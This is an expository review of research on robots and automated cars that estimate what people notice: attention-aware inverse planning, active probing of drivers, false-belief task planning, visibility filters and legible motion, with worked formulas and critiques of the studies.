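In the new experiment, the gain came entirely from mazes with important obstacles on both sides. The effect also varied widely between people, and a few showed almost none. But the finding suggests that a person may overlook an important object surrounded by irrelevant ones, such as a robot parked among trolleys.

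It is also unclear how a person could choose a construal this way. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by trying every possible subset of obstacles, but they do not suggest that people do the same. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out that calculating an object's exact value requires first planning with the whole scene, which takes more work than the simplification saves. They propose instead that a person imagines following a route one step at a time, adds an object when the imagined route runs into it, and gradually forgets objects that are no longer needed.

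Chen and colleagues' step-by-step model did only slightly better than value-guided construal on one of the memory tests (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.93). Its advantage was much larger when participants had to uncover obstacles with a mouse (0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in another). The two models' predictions differ most for objects that affect what happens along the way but not the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking people where a ball would land after falling through obstacles, some of which deflected it without changing where it landed. People remembered those obstacles well, and the correlation with memory was 0.84 for the step-by-step model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

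Predicting a falling ball differs from planning a route, and value-guided construal did reasonably well in the mazes. Still, a machine that uses it to infer attention could be wrong about objects that a person noticed but that did not affect the outcome.

### From actions back to attention

Sounak Banerjee and colleagues run the model in reverse in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They first add a bias for each kind of object, because people's attention also depends on habit and on what stands out. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while a driver from southern California may not. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the bias towards attending to objects of kind $i$, and a negative weight is a bias towards ignoring them. The probability that a driver plans with the subset $C$ in a scene $s$ is

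$$P(C \mid s, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big)$$

The first two terms are the value of the plan and the cost of the objects, as before. $\phi_i$ counts the objects of kind $i$ in the subset. The driver usually picks a subset with a high total but sometimes picks another.

An observer sees only the driver's path $\zeta$, a series of situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The likelihood of the path, meaning its probability for a given set of weights, is

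$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(C \mid s_1, \lambda) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For each subset, the observer multiplies the probability that the person chose it by the probability that someone planning with it would have taken every action in the path. The sum of these products over all the subsets is the likelihood. *Maximum-likelihood fitting* then searches for the weights that make the observed path most probable. Researchers can estimate other hidden limits, such as the width of a person's view, in the same way.

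Banerjee and colleagues first tried this on a small grid. A simulated car earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways with a probability of 0.4. They created 1,000 simulated drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and had each make 125 drives through 25 layouts. The fitting recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but often got the weight for parked cars wrong.

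For a single object, the formula gives the natural logarithm of the odds that the driver includes it as the improvement in the plan, minus 1, plus $\lambda$. A cone on the route lowers the score by 10 points, so the driver probably includes it only if $\lambda$ is above −9. A parked car on the route turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so including it improves the plan by about 200 points, and even a driver with a $\lambda$ of −50 will almost certainly include it. Drivers with very different weights therefore steer round the parked car in the same way, and their paths provide little information about the weights.

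This result also points to a weakness in the model. It implies that people hardly ever overlook an object that could cause a disaster, but real drivers do pull out in front of motorcycles.

### Ignoring the ice or liking it

The usual way to learn from someone's behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes the person is fully aware of their situation and infers what they want from what they do. If a driver keeps going over ice because they haven't noticed it, an observer using this method would conclude that the driver gets some reward from it, mistaking inattention for a preference.

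Inattention and preference can both explain why a driver heads towards ice, but they predict different responses to a warning. A driver who missed the ice will steer round it once warned, whereas a driver who enjoys ice will carry on. A machine that attributes the path to preference has no reason to give the warning.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for a case in which the data would contradict the false explanation. They simulated 100 drives by a driver with a bias to ignore ice, in a layout with two icy gaps between cones. The driver used both gaps about equally often. They then fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model to these drives. The model was given the real rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, as well as adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver valued future rewards. The simulated driver from the best fit went through the first icy gap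 and largely avoided the second. It was also more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

So the path can sometimes rule out a preference as the explanation. But the researchers chose this layout to make the point, and a different kind of bonus might have fitted better. They also gave their own method the driver's real goals, and the problem is harder for an observer who knows neither what a driver wants nor what the driver has noticed.

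### Ten scenes from real traffic

The second test used the driving simulator GPUDrive and ten traffic scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded on real roads. Banerjee and colleagues chose scenes in which the driver had to give way, merge or change lanes. They replaced the driver with a neural network trained to drive, and simulated inattention by hiding vehicles from it. In one motorway scene, the network drove round the vehicle ahead when that vehicle was visible, but crashed when only a vehicle behind was visible.

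The three biases in this test concerned how far a vehicle was from straight ahead, how much its direction of travel differed from the driver's, and whether it was getting closer. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights and recorded 80 nine-second drives for each driver, a total of 12 minutes. The fitted weights were close to the true ones. The estimates were worse with less than 12 minutes of data and improved little with more, up to 75 minutes.

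A car can easily spend 12 minutes learning its own driver's habits, but it has far less time to learn those of a stranger at a junction. The calculation is also slow. Processing those 12 minutes for one set of weights took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The Waymo test left out the theory's trade-off between a better plan and a simpler one. Each simulated driver could see exactly one other vehicle, so every subset had the same penalty of one point. The subset stayed the same throughout a drive, whereas a real driver may notice a car halfway through a manoeuvre. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated driver did.

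The most important limitation is that both tests fitted only synthetic behaviour. The same model generated the drives and was then fitted to them, so the tests show that the fitting works if people attend to objects as the model assumes. Banerjee and colleagues call a test on human behaviour an important next step.

*Inferring Hidden Attentional States in Driving* (2026) describes a related model fitted to data from 18 people in a realistic driving simulator. It estimates how distracted each person is from moment to moment, and how much that person values a secondary task compared with driving safely. The model detected distraction better than a common rule based on two-second glances. Some drivers were very cautious, while others gave the secondary task a high value even when heavily distracted. However, the model uses glances and pupil size as well as speed, so the result doesn't show that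 distraction can be inferred from actions alone.

### Two drivers who behave alike

A person's actions don't always show whether they are inattentive or acting on a preference. For example, an automated car is trying to merge in front of a driver on the motorway. It initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the driver being attentive and courteous, 0.2 to attentive and assertive, and 0.2 to inattentive. An assertive driver has seen the merging car and doesn't want to let it in. The automated car assumes that in any given second, a courteous driver has a 0.2 chance of not slowing down, while an assertive or inattentive driver has a 0.9 chance.

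The driver does not slow down for two seconds. If the driver's type stays the same and the two seconds count as separate pieces of evidence, a Bayesian update gives these results:

| Driver | At the start | Calculation | After two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and courteous | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024 | 0.07 |
| Attentive and assertive | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 | 0.47 |
| Inattentive | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 | 0.47 |

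The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.348. The driver is probably not courteous. The car's awareness estimate, which adds the probabilities of the two attentive types, has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.53. But the assertive and inattentive types are tied, and more watching will not separate them, because every further second multiplies both by the same number. If the car had started with 0.3 for assertive and 0.1 for inattentive, the ratio would have stayed at three to one.

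The automated car does not always need to know whether the other driver is assertive or inattentive. If it can drop in behind, it should do so in either case. The difference matters when the car might need the other driver to brake in an emergency, which an assertive driver can do but an inattentive one may not, or when the car has to decide whether to sound the horn.

### Moving to see who reacts

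An automated car can test whether a nearby driver is paying attention by doing something that an attentive driver would respond to. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea, known as *active information gathering*. The car might drift slightly towards the next lane to see what the driver there does. An attentive driver slows down to make room or speeds up to close the gap, while a distracted driver carries on as before.

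Suppose the merging car in the example makes such a movement. A courteous driver has a 0.9 chance of visibly changing speed in response, and an assertive driver has a 0.8 chance. An inattentive driver has a 0.1 chance of visibly changing speed by coincidence. If the driver does not visibly change speed, the probability that they are inattentive rises from 0.47 to 0.81. If they do, it falls to 0.10.

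Sadigh and colleagues' planner looks for movements like this by calculating how much each one should reduce the car's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when the car is sure of the driver's type and largest when all types are equally likely:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$$

Here $b(\varphi)$ is the probability the car gives to each type of driver $\varphi$. A movement's value as a test is the entropy before it minus the expected entropy afterwards. In the example, the small movement is worth about 0.41 bits and another second of watching about 0.12. The planner adds a score for driving well and avoiding collisions, with a weight the researchers set by trial, so that the car doesn't crash to learn about the driver.

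The researchers tried three manoeuvres: nudging towards another lane, braking in front of the driver, and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some drives, participants concentrated on avoiding collisions, and in others they played a game on a phone. Each person encountered both the probing car and a car that only observed.

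The two kinds of car, averaged together, assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car was more accurate than the watching car, giving higher probabilities for attentive drivers and lower ones for distracted drivers. It also backed off when a driver failed to react, by returning to its own lane, braking less, or reversing out of the junction.

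A test of eight young people in a simulator is too small to establish how well this would work on a road. The statistics look unusually strong for such a small group, probably because the analysis used many readings from every drive.

The study also did not include the tie from the merging example. The car chose between only two types of driver, attentive and distracted. Sadigh and colleagues modelled the distracted driver as one who cares less about collisions, which treats inattention as a preference. Their calculation also assumes that both types of driver know in advance what the automated car will do, which is a form of the full-awareness assumption. The method still worked because it only needs the two types to react differently, but it could confuse a distracted driver with a reckless one.

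Probing is most dangerous for inattentive drivers, the people it is meant to identify. An attentive driver can easily cope with a car that brakes in front of them, but a driver looking at a phone may run into it. Sadigh and colleagues call safe exploration a crucial problem, and had not tested whether people would accept being probed. They also suggest that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

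A probe can also change what it measures. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of an automated vehicle that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may just be doing as asked. Feng argues that research has yet to separate the behaviour that such a prompt reveals from the behaviour it produces, and that asking uses up attention and time that the driver may need. A nudge from another car can similarly make an inattentive driver look up and become attentive.

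### When a probe is worth making

Sadigh and colleagues had to decide how much the car should value information compared with driving well. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, remove the need for that decision. Their planner predicts how the driver might respond to each movement, what the car would learn from the response, and how it could then drive better. The car probes only if the expected benefit to its driving outweighs the drawbacks of probing. In the merging example, a car that would merge behind either driver does not probe, because the information would not change what it does.

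An exact calculation would take far too long, so the planner branches into a few possible responses and accounts for learning only in the first steps of its plan. Hu and Fisac also treat distraction as a matter of degree, modelling the driver's behaviour as a mixture of a focused policy, which makes room for the automated car, and a distracted policy, which does not. They tested the planner in simulated driving.

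Some newer planners are less useful for judging attention because they sort drivers by willingness to yield. In a simulation from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a merging car accelerates to provoke a response, sees the other driver yield, and concludes that the driver is "cautious" and not "aggressive". *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) sorts drivers into three types: aggressive, neutral and cooperative. If a driver fails to yield because they are looking at a phone, both planners would probably classify them as aggressive. That classification may be good enough for deciding whether to merge, but the car couldn't use it to judge whether sounding the horn would help.

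In *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), the less sure a simulated car is about the other driver, the more reason it has to probe and the larger the safety margin it must keep. Over 5,000 simulations, the car completed 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of junction crossings, more than the other planners tested. It collided in 1.2% of merges and 1.4% of crossings, the lowest rates in the comparison, but these rates would be unacceptable on a road.

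Wang and colleagues describe the driver with a single number that stays fixed throughout the encounter, so the planner predicts that its uncertainty will never grow. This is reasonable for a trait such as aggressiveness, but attention can lapse within a second. A driver who reacts to a probe may be back on the phone before the car starts to merge. A planner that estimates attention therefore has to become less certain as time passes after a reaction. Hu and Fisac's method can represent this because it allows the driver's hidden state to change between steps.

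## Planning robot actions around what a person can see

An estimate of a person's awareness helps only if the robot's planner uses it. Planners accounted for what people could see before they accounted for what people were paying attention to. *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (Sisbot, Marin-Urias and colleagues, 2007) described a planner that accounts for a person's field of vision and their preferences about where a robot should be in relation to them. It was designed to find paths that were safe, acceptable to people and easy for them to interpret.

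A planner can account for what a person can see by adding a *visibility cost*, a term in its cost function that penalizes places outside the person's field of view. A robot that could pass either in front of a seated patient or behind them would then pass in front, unless that route was much longer. But the visibility cost depends only on what the patient could see, so it is the same whether the patient is watching the robot or absorbed in a book.

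Kim and colleagues put a penalty zone around each person, with a larger radius for people who seem unaware of the robot. (The printed formula swaps the two radii, but the intention is clear from the text.) At each step the robot can continue along its route, wait, or look for another route. It chooses by solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions that depend on hidden facts, which here are people's exact positions and whether they are aware of the robot. The planner keeps a probability for each possibility and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

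Their robot counted a person as aware after about five seconds of eye contact. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 6.5 metres in that time, but the researchers assumed the robot could sense people only up to 5 metres ahead. A person walking towards the robot would therefore usually reach it before counting as aware, which makes the robot too cautious. In the trial with a real robot, a person who had once counted as aware did so permanently, even if they then turned away and took out a phone, and this simplification makes the robot too bold.

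In 25 simulated runs, the robot waited at an average distance of 1.64 from people who were aware of it and 2.25 from people who were not (the paper gives no unit). The researchers had set each simulated person's awareness and programmed the robot to stay further from unaware people, so the result confirms only that the software worked as designed. They left studying what real people think of the robot's behaviour to future work.

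Awareness can also change the planner's prediction of what a person will do. The planner in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) does not rely on unaware pedestrians to step aside, which is the right correction for the robot in the hospital corridor. But its test for awareness is too generous. A pedestrian counts as aware if the robot is either within 10 metres and within 90° of the direction their body faces, or within 60° of their gaze. The walker in the corridor would therefore count as aware, although the paper gives phone users as an example of people who may be oblivious.

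### Planning for false beliefs

These navigation planners only have to account for whether a person has noticed the robot. Someone who shares a job with a robot also needs to know what it has done. Researchers at LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, have spent several years working on planners that keep the person's beliefs separate from the true state of the world. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes a problem with the group's earlier planner, which updated both partners' beliefs whenever one of them acted, even if the other was in a different room.

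*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) uses the example of a person and a robot cooking pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove, the person has to fetch the pasta from the next room, and either of them can salt the water. If the robot adds the salt while the person is away, the person may come back and add more.

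The planner stores two values for each fact, the true one and the one the person believes. It also stores where the fact applies and whether anyone can see it directly. A person can see that a stove is on, but has to taste the water or watch someone add salt to know that the water is salted. Two rules update the person's beliefs. A person in the same room as the robot when it acts learns the effects of the action, and a person who enters a room learns all the visible facts there. The returning cook therefore knows about the stove but not about the salt.

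Correcting every false belief would be tiresome, so the planner looks for the ones that matter. It works out what the person might do next given their own beliefs, $v_H$, and then what they might do given the true facts, $v_R$. A false belief is relevant if

$$\text{next}(v_H) \neq \text{next}(v_R)$$

or if the same action would have different effects in the two cases. A cook who doesn't know about the salt may add some, whereas a cook who does know will pour in the pasta, so this belief is relevant. If the robot also wiped the counter while the person was out, the person's false belief about the counter would not affect the cooking, and the robot would not mention it.

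The robot can correct a person's relevant false beliefs by telling them the facts. The planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would solve the problem and adds them to the plan. It can also delay the action, so the robot might wait to add the salt until the person is back in the kitchen and can see it.

Favier and colleagues generated 1,536 problems from three tasks: cooking pasta, packing boxes and servicing a car. Their new planner found a valid plan for every problem, while the older planner found one for 18.7%. More than 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief, but the robot had to tell the person something in only 72.6% of the plans, or 68.1% when it could also delay actions. The researchers had built false beliefs into most of the problems from the start, so these percentages don't show how often a robot would need to tell a real cook something.

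The planner still assumes that people notice everything that happens in the room they are in. In its model, a person chopping onions with their back to the robot learns about the salt as soon as the robot adds it. The planner also can't represent doubt, because the modeled person either knows a fact or is wrong about it. But people who leave a robot alone in the kitchen expect it to have done something, even if they don't know what.

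Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, add a person's doubt about what the robot did out of their sight. In their example, a person and a robot sort cubes from two tables into two boxes, one for each table's cubes. While the person fetches a white cube from the far table, the robot puts a red cube from the main table into box 1. As far as the person knows, the red cube could be in either box, in the robot's hand or still on the table. When they return, they can see that it is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so they know it is in one of the boxes.

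If the boxes are transparent, the person can see where the red cube is, so the robot doesn't need to say anything. If the boxes are opaque, the robot can tell the person which box is empty or wait to be asked. If the main table also had a yellow cube, the robot could hold it until the person came back and then put it in box 1, which would show them where the red cube had gone.

Keeping track of all these possibilities takes a lot of computing. If the robot has $m$ choices at each step and takes $K$ steps unseen, the person may have to consider up to $m^K$ sequences of events. Planning for two cubes and two opaque boxes, with up to two unseen actions, took about 14 seconds, but with three cubes and up to four unseen actions it took about three and a half hours. The planner does this work in advance. Shekhar and colleagues recommend it for short, face-to-face tasks.

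Favier, Shekhar and Alami had not yet published a test of their planner's belief reasoning that involved people. Their 2025 paper, *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner*, describes a study with 25 participants, but that study tested whether the person or the robot should take the initiative when both act at once.

### Stepping into view

A robot can also correct a person's beliefs by letting them see what it is carrying. The planner from Hsu and colleagues does this within a single room, using a 120° field of view and the separate record of the person's knowledge described earlier. The planner adds an object to that record only after it has been in view for three time steps, to allow for the time a person needs to take it in.

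For each action the robot could take next, the planner simulates several short, random continuations. Some of them bring the robot into the person's view, which changes what the person knows and therefore what they may do next. The planner then simplifies each outcome, keeping the state of the grill, sink and chopping board, the remaining orders and the person's current job, but not exact positions. It searches further ahead in this simpler version, subtracting the steps needed and adding rewards for progress, such as 10 points for washed plates and 100 for a delivered meal. It averages the results over the jobs the person might be doing and chooses the action with the highest value.

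The robot gets no reward for being seen, so it enters the person's view only if the planner estimates that this will help finish the meal sooner. However, in the long-range part of its search, the planner makes the simplifying assumption that the person knows everything, so it accounts for limited sight only over the next few steps.

In the onion example, the view-aware robot walks beside the person for three time steps so that they see it carrying the onion before it goes to the chopping board. In another kitchen, it waits for the person to finish at the grill and turn round before it takes a plate, because otherwise the person might not know the plate was gone.

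In simulations across six kitchens, teams with the view-aware robot needed an average of 152.1 actions to finish, about 8% fewer than the 165.1 needed by teams with a robot that assumed the cook was fully aware. The simulated cook followed the same rules that the planner used to predict people.

Hsu and colleagues then tested both robots with 27 people. Participants saw the kitchen from above, with everything outside their character's field of view blacked out. They chose jobs from a menu, and the software walked their character to each one. The researchers counted how many facts the person had out-of-date knowledge about, and how many times participants interrupted a job or corrected a mistake by hand.

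In a kitchen with worktops on three sides, participants had fewer outdated beliefs (p = 0.015) and made fewer interruptions (p = 0.012) with the view-aware robot. In a kitchen built around an island, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.82 and p = 0.64). Hsu and colleagues point out that people in the island kitchen could see everything whenever they delivered a dish, so they had little need for a robot to show them things. Designers should therefore check what a room's layout already lets people see before giving a robot this behaviour.

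The researchers don't report how long participants took to finish the meals, so the evidence for the time saving comes from the simulations. Some participants also found the robot's movements inefficient or confusing. Hsu and colleagues blame the planner's approximations, but a detour made to be seen would look pointless to anyone who already knew about the onion. They also built a virtual-reality version, in which the robot took a longer route round the island to stay in view. Experts played the human role following set rules, so this version shows the behaviour but doesn't measure its benefit.

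### A filter that works with existing planners

Hsu and colleagues built an entire planner around the person's view, whereas *In View or Out of View* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to an existing planner. The existing planner's rule for choosing actions, called the *base policy*, does not account for the person's view. The filter adjusts the robot's choices to bring the robot into the person's view or keep it out.

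The robot does not know how wide the person's view is, so the filter keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each possible viewing angle $\theta$. The view is a cone centred on the direction the person is facing. After every human action $a_H$, the filter updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid \text{history}, \theta)\, b_{t-1}(\theta)$$

Suppose a driver's viewing angle is equally likely to be 30° or 90°. A slow car is in the next lane, 30° to the left of straight ahead. A driver with the 90° view can see it, because that view extends 45° to each side, but a driver with the 30° view, which extends only 15° to each side, cannot. The driver starts to move into that lane. If the probability of this move is 0.05 for a driver who can see the car and 0.6 for one who cannot, the probability that the driver has the 30° view rises from 0.5 to 0.92.

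The update can only be as accurate as its model of the person, which in this case is a set of handwritten rules. Unless those rules allow for assertive drivers, the same ambiguity arises as with the merging car, and the filter will wrongly infer that a driver who saw the slow car and cut in anyway has a narrow view.

The next step is to simulate each action the robot might take. In the simulation, the robot takes that action first and then follows its base policy, while the person behaves as the model predicts. The filter calculates the fraction of the next $H$ steps that the robot would spend in view:

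$$C_\theta(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[v_k(\theta)\big]$$

Here $v_k(\theta)$ is 1 if the robot is inside the cone at step $k$ and 0 if it is not. Averaging over the possible angles gives the overall score, $\bar{C}(a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,C_\theta(a)$. The robot then takes the action that minimises

$$-\log \pi_R(a) + w\,\bar{C}(a)$$

where $\pi_R(a)$ is the probability that the base policy gives to the action, and $w$ is a weight set by the designer (λ in the paper). This is the same as multiplying each probability by $e^{-w\bar{C}(a)}$ and taking the action with the largest result. A positive $w$ keeps the robot out of view, a negative $w$ brings it into view, and zero leaves the base policy as it was.

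For example, a kitchen robot can reach the sink by going behind the cook or in front. The base policy gives the route behind a probability of 0.6 and the route in front 0.4. The filter assigns a probability of 0.75 to the cook having a 60° viewing angle and 0.25 to 90°. On the route in front, the robot would be visible 60% of the time with the narrower angle and all of the time with the wider one, a weighted average of 70%. On the route behind, the figures are 10% and 50%, a weighted average of 20%. With $w = -1$, the route in front scores $0.4 \times e^{0.7} = 0.81$ and the route behind scores $0.6 \times e^{0.2} = 0.73$, so the robot goes in front. With $w = 1$, the scores are 0.20 and 0.49, so it goes behind.

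Several limits keep the filter from interfering with the robot's main job. The filter never picks an action to which the base policy gives zero probability, and it considers only the highest-ranked options. It rejects any option that would take too much longer than the base policy's choice. If no option qualifies, or if the viewing angle is still too uncertain, the robot follows the base policy's choice.

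The filter has no safety check of its own. Fu and colleagues assume that the base policy gives unsafe actions a probability of zero, which works when the policy ranks a list of options. Some driving policies produce a single acceleration, and for those the filter tries slightly higher and lower values. Even a small change to a safe acceleration could make it unsafe, so a real car would need a separate check after the filter.

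The method is fast enough to run while the robot works. In the cooking game, it took 91 milliseconds per decision, compared with less than one millisecond for the base policy alone.

### Simulated cooks and drivers

Fu and colleagues tested the filter in a cooking game and a motorway simulator. In the cooking game, a robot and a simulated person worked in separate parts of a kitchen and had to pass each other ingredients. They could deliver up to three dishes per round. The simulated person remembered where things were for 40 time steps after last seeing them.

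The in-view filter raised the average number of dishes with all three base policies: from 1.16 to 1.40, from 1.14 to 1.39, and from 0.69 to 1.06. The weakest of the three, called Bayes, infers what the person is doing but assumes that they can see everything. Its results show that being seen was not the only thing that helped:

| Viewing angle | Bayes alone | With out-of-view filter | With in-view filter |
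|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 90° | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 360° | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.50 |

With a viewing angle of 60° or more, a robot that avoided the person's view did almost as well as one that sought it, and both did much better than Bayes alone. Most of the gain at these angles must therefore come from something other than visibility. Perhaps Bayes often chose poorly, so almost any change helped. Visibility clearly mattered at 30°, where avoiding the person's view made things worse. It also mattered for the two better base policies. With them, the in-view filter helped at every angle, while the out-of-view filter made little difference on average at the wider angles.

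In the motorway simulator, the person drove through dense traffic for 60 seconds, and the filter adjusted the acceleration of every car within 45 metres. Here it was better for the other cars to stay out of view. When the base policy was a trained neural network, the filter reduced collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per session and the person's lane changes from 13.3 to 10.0. When the base policy was a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead, the filter reduced collisions at viewing angles of 60° and 90° and let the person drive about 180 metres further. Cars ahead sped up and left the driver's view, so the driver braked less.

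Neither filter helped at 30° with the standard model. The simulated driver mostly hit cars it had never seen, and rearranging the visible traffic could not prevent those collisions.

### Twelve people and a masked screen

Fu and colleagues then had 12 people play both games with everything outside their character's view masked. Six had a viewing angle of 30° and six had 60°. Each person played one cooking round and one driving session with each version of the robots, in varying order and without being told which was which.

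| Result | Base policy | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: jobs completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Cooking: dishes delivered, all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving: collisions per session | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Driving: distance in metres | 1,779 | 1,855 | 1,733 |

The cooking result is large and consistent across participants. The difference between the in-view robot and the base policy has a p-value below 0.001, which the test used can reach with 12 people only if at least 11 of them did better with the in-view robot. Ten of the 12 ranked the in-view robot first. One participant wrote that it seemed to be "intentionally showing the player it is carrying the food".

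But the comparison with the base policy overstates the value of being seen. The study used Bayes, the weakest of the three base policies in simulation, and nobody delivered a dish with it. The out-of-view robot also outperformed it, with 5.67 jobs to 3.17, as it had in most of the simulations. Comparing the in-view robot with the out-of-view robot better isolates the effect of visibility. Participants completed about twice as many jobs with the in-view robot as with the out-of-view robot, and nearly four times as many as with Bayes.

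The interface also favoured the in-view robot, which explains some of the difference. Participants chose jobs from a menu that offered only what their character could know about, so they could choose to look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. A real cook who couldn't find the onions could guess that the robot had moved them and go to look, but participants with an unseen robot couldn't. If completed searches counted as jobs, which the paper doesn't specify, they would also raise the in-view robot's total. The dishes are better evidence of useful work, although six dishes among 12 people is only half a dish each, out of a possible three.

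The driving result is much weaker. Each average covers 12 sessions, which works out to 15 collisions with the base policy, 14 with the out-of-view cars and 17 with the in-view cars. The claimed reduction is therefore one collision, and Fu and colleagues report no significance test for it. The study also used the standard car-following model and gave half of the participants the 30° view, a combination for which neither filter helped in simulation. Participants drove 4% further with the out-of-view cars, and seven of the 12 liked them best. They rated these cars significantly more helpful than the base policy (p = 0.036), but the other four ratings showed no significant difference.

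In both games, the mask made the person's view match the filter's model. The viewing angle stayed fixed, everything inside the cone was clear, and everything outside it was invisible. Real drivers have mirrors, turn their heads and detect movement at the edge of their vision, and they may look at a car without noticing it. The study tests what happens when people lack information, and provides little evidence about inattention. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter assumes a constant view, while real attention shifts during a task. They give no figures for how often the filter identified the correct angle.

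Kolb and colleagues proposed a probability of noticing for their household robot, which could replace $v_k$ here without changing the rest of the calculation. A robot in front of someone reading a phone would then score little for being in view, so the planner might choose a better moment or another way to get the person's attention.

### Should a car stay out of a driver's sight?

There is a reasonable case for cars that keep out of a driver's way, because a driver with fewer vehicles nearby has fewer to watch and brakes less often. Participants in the study seem to have appreciated this, and one described the cars that stayed out of view as actively making way.

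However, the filter's score does not distinguish between making way for a driver and hiding from one. A car that has pulled far ahead and a car just behind the driver's shoulder both spend no time in view, so both get the best possible score. In the experiments, the cars mostly sped up and moved away, but a car could also score well by slowing down into the driver's blind spot and staying there.

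This is the most dangerous place to be unseen. A driver who doesn't know about a car may steer into its lane, and then only the unseen car can prevent a crash, as with the robot in the hospital corridor. Human drivers learn not to linger in blind spots for the same reason. Hsu and colleagues describe a driver who moves into another driver's view to signal a lane change. The simulated drivers with the narrowest view mostly hit cars they had never seen, which is further evidence against hiding.

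A car should therefore accept being unseen only when it is so far away that nothing the driver does in the next few seconds could cause a collision. At closer range, it should move into view or increase the distance, and until then it should plan as if the driver doesn't know it is there. A single $w$ for all driving cannot express this, because the right choice depends on the distance and on what each vehicle is about to do.

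An experiment could separate the two explanations for the driving results by comparing the out-of-view filter with one that ignores the driver's view and simply leaves more room. If the second performed equally well, there would be no reason to penalise visibility. Fu and colleagues suggest training robots to decide when to be seen. A car trained this way would also need a reward that favours open space over blind spots.

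Staying out of sight is easier to justify indoors, where a slow robot can stop almost at once. In the cooking game, two of the 12 participants preferred the out-of-view robot, and Fu and colleagues suggest that such people may like to work with as little interaction as possible. A hospital robot could reasonably wait outside a nurse's view while the nurse measures out a drug, as long as it stays where the nurse won't step back into it.

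## Making robot movement understandable to distracted people

Once a robot is in someone's view, its movement must also show what it is about to do. The filter from Fu and colleagues could bring the delivery robot into view at the far end of the hospital corridor, but if the robot drives down the middle, an approaching walker can't tell which side it will take. Research on legibility tries to solve this by shaping the robot's path. Early work assumed that the observer watched the whole movement, so researchers have had to adapt it for people who see only part of the movement or pay little attention.

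### Guessing the goal from the path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who expects robots to move efficiently. The observer sees a robot travel from its start $S$ to its current position $Q$ and considers how much of a detour this would be on the way to each possible goal $G$. The bigger the detour, the less likely the goal:

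$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\big(-[\,C(S,Q) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,]\big)$$

Here $P(G)$ is the probability the observer initially gave to the goal, and $C(S,Q)$ is the cost of the path so far. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest cost from the start. The part in square brackets is the extra cost of the detour.

Suppose a robot is 5 metres from each of two doors, which are 3 metres apart, and is going to the one on the right. An observer initially thinks the doors equally likely, then judges between them by how many metres of detour the robot's path would involve for each. If the robot drives 2 metres straight towards the right-hand door, it has made no detour for that door but a 0.55-metre detour for the other, so the observer gives the right-hand door a probability of 0.63. If it swings out to the right for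 those 2 metres instead, it adds 0.2 metres to its journey, but the detour for the left-hand door grows to 1.2 metres and the probability rises to 0.73.

A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal, $G^*$, over the journey:

$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

$T$ is the journey's duration, so the weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, when a clear signal is most useful. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes a planner that starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly bends it to raise the score.

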